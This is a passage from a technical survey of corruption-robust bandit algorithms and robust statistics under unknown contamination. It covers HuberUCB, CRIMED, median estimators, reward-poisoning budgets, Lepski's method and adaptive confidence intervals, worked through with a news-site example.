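An earlier algorithm, from *Corruption-Tolerant Bandit Learning* (Kapoor, Patel and Kar, 2019), did about as well in these simulations. It replaces the average in UCB with the median. According to Niss and Tewari, its regret guarantee covers normally distributed rewards and contamination of bounded size, though the learner needn't know the bound. Basu and colleagues add that the guarantee requires ε to be smaller than Δ/σ.

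### Huber's estimator and heavy tails

In the model of Basu and colleagues, rewards are corrupted at random, and the uncorrupted rewards need only have finite variance. One of their examples is a beekeeper who counts dead mites by hand to compare treatments. The counts vary far more than a simple model predicts, and some are probably mistakes.

The HuberUCB algorithm uses the Huber estimator with β at least 4σ. Let p be the probability that an honest reward lies within β/2 of its mean. As n grows, the radius falls towards 2βε/(p − ε). If the rewards are skewed, the estimator also misses the mean by up to 2σ²/β on clean data, and the radius must cover that too. A larger β reduces this error but gives false rewards more influence. If we ignore the denominator p − ε, the sum of the two terms is 2βε + 2σ²/β, which is smallest at β = σ/√ε, where it equals 4σ√ε. With 1% contamination that is 0.4σ,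 so the learner can't rely on this bound to separate skewed arms whose means are close.

For symmetric rewards and β = 4σ, the regret depends on a reduced gap,

Δ̃ = Δ(p − ε) − 32σε.

If Δ̃ is positive and not too large compared with σ, the learner plays an inferior arm on the order of (σ²/Δ̃²) log T times. A very large gap doesn't reduce the number of plays indefinitely. Basu and colleagues prove that, for 0-or-1 rewards whose gap is more than 2σ, some contaminated problems require at least about

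log T / ((1 − 2ε) log((1 − ε)/ε))

plays of an inferior arm. With ε = 5% and a million rounds this is about five. A single reward can't be decisive when it might be false.

HuberUCB also has to play every arm a number of times proportional to log t before it uses the index. If all of an arm's rewards happen to be false, no estimator can detect it. This happens with probability εⁿ for n rewards, so keeping the error probability at most 1/t² requires n to grow like log t. With ε = 1% and p = 3/4, the rule requires about 115 plays of each arm by the millionth round.

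The simulations are weaker evidence than they appear. Basu and colleagues report logarithmic regret for HuberUCB on three kinds of rewards, but with β between 0.1σ and 1.5σ, well below the theorem's minimum of 4σ. In one test, the best two arms give a reward of 1 with probability 0.99 and 0.97, and 3% contamination changes the observed rates to about 0.960 and 0.971, which reverses their order. A Huber estimator with the same β for both arms would also rank them in the wrong order, since for rewards of 0 or 1 it depends only on the share of 1s. Any success in telling these arms apart must come from giving each arm its own β based on its variance, which nearly reveals the mean when rewards are 0 or 1.

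Computing the estimator from scratch each round takes time quadratic in T. A faster version, SeqHuberUCB, recomputes it only when an arm's number of rewards reaches a power of two and makes a small correction in between. Its regret bound is about three to four times larger than the original's.

### Medians and the smallest detectable gap

If honest rewards are normal with a known variance, it is possible to say exactly how small a gap the learner can detect. Agrawal, Mathieu and colleagues (2023), in *CRIMED*, work this out for variance 1. Suppose all the false rewards from an arm are enormous. The median of the mixture is then the point x at which (1 − ε)Φ(x) = 1/2, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and x is measured from the arm's mean. Contamination can push one arm's median up by this amount and another's down by the same amount, so the medians are certain to stay in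 order only if the gap exceeds

Δmin = 2Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε))).

Δmin is 0.025 standard deviations for ε = 1%, 0.13 for 5% and 0.28 for 10%. Agrawal and colleagues prove that no other estimator could do better, because suitable contamination gives the two arms exactly the same distribution when the gap between their means is Δmin or less.

When the gap between arms exceeds Δmin, any algorithm with low regret on every such problem must play an inferior arm about ln T / kl^ε times under the worst contamination, over a large number of rounds T. Here kl^ε is the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence that contamination can leave between two arms. With a gap of one standard deviation, the divergence is 0.5 on clean data and about 0.26 with ε = 5%, so the required number of plays over a million rounds rises from 28 to 54.

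CRIMED, the algorithm, matches this bound as T grows. It gives each arm the index

n · kl^ε(arm's median − Δmin, highest median) + log n

and plays the arm with the smallest. The first term measures the evidence that the arm is inferior. Subtracting Δmin allows for contamination having made the observed gap that much smaller than the real one.

Like HuberUCB, CRIMED starts by playing every arm a fixed number of times. With ε = 5% and a million rounds, its formula gives about 220 plays per arm, four times the 54 in the leading term. Agrawal and colleagues believe this phase is necessary only for their proof, and in their simulations a version without it had lower regret.

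Those simulations used three normal arms with means 0.8, 0.9 and 1, a standard deviation of 0.5 and 1% contamination over 10,000 rounds. In two of the three settings, the false rewards were centred at 10 for the inferior arms and −20 for the best one, and IMED, the version that uses ordinary averages, had linear regret. Both versions of CRIMED did better than HuberUCB. The gaps of 0.1 are well above the minimum of about 0.013 for this standard deviation, so these simulations fall within the range of their theorem, unlike the two earlier sets of experiments.

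The table compares the three guarantees for normal rewards over a million rounds, with β = 4σ for HuberUCB.

| Algorithm | Rewards covered | What the learner must know | Bias term at ε = 1% | Largest ε covered when the gap is σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| crUCB, trimmed mean | sub-Gaussian | bounds on ε and σ | 0.37σ | 0.7% |
| HuberUCB | finite variance | ε, each arm's σ, a suitable β | 0.085σ | 2.9% |
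| CRIMED | normal | ε, σ, T | 0.013σ | 27.7% |

Much of the difference comes from the theorems' assumptions. CRIMED requires the mean and median to be equal, which is not generally true of skewed rewards. The median is nearly useless for click data, because it is 0 for any headline with a click rate below 50%.

### Why a robust average doesn't stop a budgeted attack

In all these models, false rewards make up a limited share of each arm's data, but an attacker limited only by a total budget can use all of it on one arm.

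Suppose rewards from headlines A and B are normal with means 1 and 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The site runs UCB with medians and the radius √(2 ln t / n). An attacker changes just over half of A's rewards to −1, so A's median is about −1. The site then shows A only while √(2 ln t / n) is at least 1, or about 28 times in a million visits. The attacker has falsified about 15 rewards, or 0.0015% of the total but more than half of those from A.

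The median makes the attack harder because the attacker must falsify a majority of A's rewards, whereas one low enough reward would suffice against an ordinary average. But the site shows A only on the order of log T times, so a majority of A's rewards is also of order log T. Trimming doesn't help either once false rewards exceed the trimmed share, and no estimator helps if the attacker falsifies every reward from A.

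Random contamination almost never does this. With ε = 1%, the probability that at least 15 of 28 rewards are false is about 3 in 10²³. The adversary of Niss and Tewari can't do it either, because the limit on its corruption applies to each arm at every moment. For example, with ε = 5%, none of the first 19 rewards from each arm can be false.

Niss and Tewari also tried breaking this rule by putting all the false rewards at the start of the run. Every algorithm they tested did poorly, including their own, although Tsallis-INF and a similar algorithm recovered somewhat. They describe this kind of attack as an open problem for short runs.

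### When ε is wrong

Estimates of ε can be very rough. Niss and Tewari cite research finding that between 2% and 30% of paid online participants gave low-quality answers, even after screening.

Setting ε too low does the most damage when the average itself depends on ε. Suppose a second bot changes the 7 to 95 in the example of the ten readings. The trimmed mean with α = 10% now removes only one of the two false readings and rises from 5.25 to 16.25. The median stays at 5 and the Huber estimator with β = 3 rises only to 5.5, since neither uses ε.

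HuberUCB uses ε to set its confidence radius, and CRIMED uses it in its index and initial exploration. If ε is set too low, the learner gives its evidence too much weight and may abandon a good arm too soon. This resembles the earlier case of KL-UCB with an underestimated variance, so logarithmic regret is probably not guaranteed here either.

Setting ε too high mainly causes extra exploration. If CRIMED assumes ε = 5% when the data are clean and the gap is one standard deviation, the leading term is about 41 plays of an inferior arm over a million rounds instead of 28. The guarantee also covers fewer problems, because it excludes gaps below the assumed Δmin. In Niss and Tewari's simulations, assuming a little contamination in clean data made only a small difference, and slightly underestimating ε did little harm. Errors in σ mattered more. Overestimating σ raised regret, while underestimating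 it often lowered regret, as is common with UCB algorithms.

Basu and colleagues suggest estimating σ from the data with a robust method, but consider ε much harder to estimate. The usual methods look for points far from the bulk of the data, and false rewards need not be far away. When they varied the assumed ε in a test with 2% contamination, the effect was hard to assess because changing ε also changed the length of the initial exploration. They leave adapting to an unknown ε to future work. Agrawal and colleagues report the more basic problem that a valid confidence interval for the true mean cannot be constructed without a known bound on ε. Every index in this section depends on such an interval.

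## Unknown contamination in robust statistics

Every index in the last section needed a bound on ε, the share of false rewards. Part of the reason already appears when a statistician estimates a single mean from n observations, with no actions to choose. Not knowing ε hardly affects that estimate, but it severely limits what anyone can say about its accuracy.

### Why the median needs no guess

Suppose the news site wants to know how long readers spend on a story. Honest reading times follow a normal distribution with an unknown mean θ and a standard deviation of one minute. The recorded times are subject to Huber contamination, and the site doesn't know ε.

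Suppose the site has 10,000 readings, and 100 of them are false and far too high. The median is about the 5,000th reading from the bottom. Without the false readings, it would be about the 4,950th, so they move the median up by 50 places. Near the middle there are about 40 genuine readings in every hundredth of a minute, so 50 places amount to about 0.013 minutes. The shift is the same whether the false readings are 20 minutes or 600.

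The error from contamination is therefore proportional to ε, and chance adds an error of order 1/√n. Luo and Gao (2024), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals*, give explicit constants. When n is large and ε is small, the median is within

2.57 · (1.36/√n + ε)

standard deviations of θ with probability at least 95%. With 10,000 readings and ε = 1%, this is about 0.06 minutes. No estimator can improve on the order 1/√n + ε, and the median achieves it without using ε at all. The site does the same calculation whether 1% or 10% of its readings are false.

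With d measurements per reader, the optimal error is of order √(d/n) + ε, and taking the median of each measurement separately no longer achieves it. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (Chen, Gao and Ren, 2015) shows that Tukey's median, a generalisation of the median to several dimensions, does achieve it. Tukey's median can also be computed without knowing ε, but the computation takes too long when d is large.

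### Lepski's method

Many other estimators, such as the trimmed mean, take the share of false data as an input. Lepski's method, which dates from 1991 and began with other estimation problems, chooses this input from the data:

1. Run the estimator once for each of several guesses β of the share.
2. For each guess, calculate an error bound f(β) that holds if the true share is at most β.
3. Treat two estimates as consistent if they differ by no more than the sum of their error bounds.
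4. Keep the smallest guess whose estimate is consistent with those of all larger guesses.

Suppose the true mean reading time is 5 minutes, 3% of the readings are false, and the site has so many readings that chance errors are negligible. The site computes trimmed means by removing the guessed share of readings from each end. The table's error bound is the largest error that false readings can cause if they make up at most the guessed share. False readings cause this error when they are all extremely high or all extremely low.

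| Guess | Error bound | Estimate if the false readings are 30 minutes | Estimate if they are 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03 | 5.54 | 5.13 |
| 2% | 0.05 | 5.31 | 5.10 |
| 4% | 0.09 | 5.06 | 5.06 |
| 8% | 0.17 | 5.05 | 5.05 |
| 16% | 0.34 | 5.05 | 5.05 |

If the false readings are 30 minutes, the estimates for 1% and 2% differ by 0.23, more than the 0.08 their bounds allow. The estimates for 2% and 4% differ by 0.25, more than the 0.14 allowed. The estimate for 4% is consistent with those for both larger guesses, so the site reports that estimate, 5.06.

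If the false readings are 10 minutes, all five estimates are consistent, and the site keeps the guess of 1% although 3% of the readings are false. This does little harm, since the estimate of 5.13 is still close to 5. Lepski's method rejects a guess that is too small only when the mistake noticeably changes the estimate, so the guess it keeps shouldn't be read as an estimate of ε.

To bound the error, let v be the smallest guess that is at least ε, here 4%. Every estimate with a guess of v or more is within its error bound of θ, so these estimates are all consistent with one another, and the method keeps some guess s no larger than v. The estimate for s is within f(s) + f(v) of the estimate for v, which is within f(v) of θ. Since f(s) is at most f(v), the total error is at most 3f(v), or 0.28 minutes in the example.

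### Any estimator can adapt

Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar (2022), in *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level*, turn this argument into a general reduction. It converts any estimator that is accurate to within f(β) whenever its input β is at least ε into one that doesn't need β and has an error of about 3f(ε). The proof uses only distances between estimates, so θ can also be a vector or a probability distribution.

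A second version reduces the factor from three to two. It draws a ball of radius f(β) around the estimate for each guess β, finds the smallest guess whose ball shares a point with the balls of all larger guesses, and reports any point common to all of these balls. Jain and colleagues prove that no rule based only on the estimates and their error bounds can guarantee a factor below two. Finding a common point can be difficult in high dimensions, whereas the first version only compares pairs of estimates.

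It takes only 64 guesses to cover every contamination share from 0.1% to 40% if each guess is 10% larger than the next. This spacing increases the error by roughly another 10%. All the guesses use the same data, so each extra one adds only computing time.

The reduction requires a known function f. Depersin and Lecué (2019), in *Robust subgaussian estimation of a mean vector in nearly linear time*, call this requirement the price of adaptation, because their error bound depends on the covariance of the honest data. Loose bounds also weaken the test, as *Adversarially Robust Topological Inference* (2022) warns. If the site tripled all its error bounds, it would accept the 2% guess in the 30-minute example and report 5.31.

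The method can fail altogether if the standard deviation σ is unknown too. In an example equivalent to one from Jain and colleagues, 90% of the recorded times are 0 and 10% are 21 minutes. All of them may be honest, in which case the mean is 2.1, or the 10% may be false and nobody reads the story, in which case the true mean is 0. If the honest distribution can be anything with finite variance, the best possible error is of order σ√ε when the statistician knows either σ or ε. This is zero in both cases, because ε is 0 in the first and σ is 0 in the second. An estimator given neither σ nor ε could match it only by returning both 2.1 and 0 from the same data.

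In practice, the assumed share of corrupted data may matter less than these examples suggest. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025) fixed the true share at 20% and varied the assumed share from 1% to 46%. Most estimators' performance barely changed, and only one, based on gradient descent, got worse when the assumed share was too low. The experiment tested particular kinds of corruption, not the worst case.

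### Why an interval is harder

In the example with false readings of 10 minutes, the site kept a guess of 1%, whose error bound is 0.03. If it reported 5.13 ± 0.03 as an interval for the mean, the interval would miss the true value of 5 because the error bound is too small, even though the estimate is good.

The median has the same problem. Its error is at most 2.57(1.36/√n + ε), but the site can't calculate this bound without ε, which it can't determine from the data.

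Luo and Gao ask how short an interval can be if it must contain θ with a fixed probability, such as 95%, for every ε up to 5% and every distribution of the false readings. The table gives the shortest possible lengths in units of σ, up to constant factors.

| | ε known | ε unknown, but at most 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the best estimate | 1/√n + ε | 1/√n + ε |
| Length of the best interval, σ known | 1/√n + ε | 1/√(log n) + 1/√(log(1/ε)) |
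| Length of the best interval, σ unknown | 1/√n + ε | constant |

Here ε is the actual share of false readings. The interval gets shorter as ε falls, but only very slowly. Even if no readings are false, its length is of order 1/√(log n) as long as the site can't rule out contamination. Halving that length takes n⁴ readings instead of n, whereas an interval of length 1/√n can be halved with four times as many readings.

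The interval can shrink because false readings under Huber's model can add to the tails of the data but can't remove honest readings from them. If the mean were much higher than 5, the data would probably contain more very long readings than they do. Luo and Gao therefore use the upper tail to limit how high θ can be and the lower tail to limit how low it can be. They combine the limits from many points in each tail, so the calculation doesn't need ε.

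### Two explanations of the same readings

Suppose the site has a million readings, all honest, with a mean of 5 minutes. Another possible explanation is that the honest mean is 5.01 and 5% of the readings are false. To produce the same data, the false readings would need the density

20φ(x) − 19φ(x − 0.01),

where φ is the standard normal density and x is the distance above 5 minutes. A density can't be negative, and this one is positive only up to about x = 5.1. Beyond that point, the honest readings under the second explanation would already be too numerous, and no false readings could correct this.

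Luo and Gao cut off the tail where the formula fails. This hardly changes the data, since only about 13% of samples of a million honest readings contain any above 10.1 minutes. An interval valid under the second explanation must therefore usually contain 5.01 even when the data are clean and the true mean is 5. By symmetry, it must usually contain 4.99 too. In most samples it is therefore at least 0.02 minutes long, while the classical interval for data known to be clean is 0.004 minutes long.

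The logarithm in the rate comes from the normal tail. The largest of n uncorrupted readings is only about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean, so collecting more data extends the usable part of the tail very slowly. If a fraction ε of the readings is actually corrupted, those readings can also hide the part of the tail that only a fraction ε of uncorrupted readings would reach. This limits the usable tail to about √(2 log(1/ε)) standard deviations and produces the second term in the length.

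The rates omit constants that matter at this sample size. If the site assumes ε = 5% and uses the median, its interval is valid and about 0.26 minutes long. On a million clean readings, Luo and Gao's printed formula gives a length of about 0.9 minutes. The conservative interval would be the better choice here, although its length never falls below a constant.

The upper limit on ε also sets the scale. If the site knows that the share is at most ε_max, the best length on clean data is of order

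1/√n + ε_max/√(log(nε_max² + e)),

where e is the base of natural logarithms. With a limit of 1/√n, or 0.1% for a million readings, not knowing the exact share has no effect on the rate. A reliable upper limit that is reasonably tight is therefore worth much more to the site than additional readings.

### Heavier tails and stronger adversaries

The interval has length 1/√n + ε for most common distributions when ε is known, but its length depends on the tail when ε is unknown. The Laplace distribution has tails that fall like e^(−x), so moving its centre by r changes the density by a factor of at most e^r at any point. If 5% of the data are false readings, they can completely hide a move of up to about 0.05, so the interval can't be shorter than about that, even with infinitely many clean readings.

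Clicks have no long tail to examine either. If the observed click rate is 60% and up to 5% of results may be false, the genuine rate could be anywhere from 57.9% to 63.2%, however many visitors the site has. For an observed rate of 50%, the range is 47.4% to 52.6%.

Luo and Gao also consider contamination that can remove honest readings as well as add false ones, as an adversary could do by choosing which readings to replace after seeing them all. This adversary can thin out the tails, so the interval for a normal mean no longer shrinks when ε is unknown, though its length is still of order 1/√n + ε when ε is known. Canonne and colleagues (2023) similarly found in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* that hypothesis testing is strictly harder when the adversary sees the samples first. The adversary's knowledge of the sample thus matters much more for intervals and tests than for estimates.

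### Follow-up work

Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions*, extend the result to d dimensions. Algorithms that run in polynomial time can estimate the mean to within order √(d/n) + ε without knowing ε. A valid confidence set must have a diameter of order

1/√(log(n/d)) + 1/√(log(1/ε)),

and computing one this small appears to be difficult. The evidence concerns statistical query algorithms, which see only approximate averages of bounded functions of the data. To guarantee a diameter of about 1/√m, they need either exponentially many averages or averages so precise that they take d^(order m) samples. Halving the diameter quadruples m. Diakonikolas and colleagues also give an algorithm with roughly this cost, so within this class the trade-off is close to exact.

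Not knowing ε makes confidence intervals longer even under milder contamination. In *Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model*, Wang, Chai and Gao (2026) assume that every reading has the same normal noise and that the adversary can only shift the means of some readings. The best estimation rate is still the same whether or not ε is known. If both ε and the variance are unknown, no valid interval can be shorter than order σn^(−1/8), which is 0.18σ for a million readings, ignoring constants.

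The problem has a partial solution in regression. *Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination* (2025) constructs intervals for a single coefficient without using ε, when the contaminating noise does not depend on the features.

### How much this explains about bandits

An estimate with an unknown error can serve as a final answer, but a bandit learner needs to know how wrong the estimate might be to decide whether to keep playing an arm. Wang and Ramdas (2023), in *Huber-Robust Confidence Sequences*, note that bandit algorithms have relied on confidence intervals since Lai and Robbins. They left open whether robust intervals require a known ε. The impossibility result of Agrawal and colleagues settled this question. It also implies that without a known bound on ε, no bandit algorithm that performs well on every contaminated problem can have logarithmic regret.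 This agrees with Luo and Gao, whose intervals assume a known upper bound on ε.

A related result concerns several learners who face similar bandit problems and share their data. *Multitask Bandit Learning Through Heterogeneous Feedback Aggregation* (2020) shows that if a learner doesn't know how similar the problems are, it can't use the others' data to shorten its confidence intervals substantially and keep them valid. This holds even if the problems are identical.

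However, a bandit learner doesn't need intervals that shrink to zero. A general analysis of UCB in *Mathematics of statistical sequential decision-making* (2024) requires only that an arm's interval become shorter than its gap. With a 5% limit on false results, the intervals for observed click rates of 60% and 50% don't overlap, so the site can choose between the headlines without knowing ε.

The theorems on intervals concern a share of a fixed data set, so extending the comparison to a total corruption budget is an interpretation. The proofs do have the same form. In both, clean data from one problem look like corrupted data from another, so a procedure that must be right in both cases has to allow for corruption even when the data are clean. The fixed guess of √(T/K) resembles the conservative interval because it allows for the largest budget the learner wants to withstand. A bandit learner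 has the advantage that its allowance of Ĉ/n shrinks quickly as it plays the arm more, but those extra plays add regret.

But intervals can't be the whole explanation, because the impossibility theorem for a strong adversary covers every algorithm, including those that never compute an interval. Against a weak adversary, Tsallis-INF adapts to an unknown budget without intervals, and COBE adapts by comparing base learners that don't require the true budget as input. COBE's test resembles Lepski's method: both compare pairs of guesses and accept one that is too small as long as it does little harm. But Lepski's method applies every guess to the same data, whereas COBE's base learners each use data from different rounds, which is why COBE needs a weak adversary.
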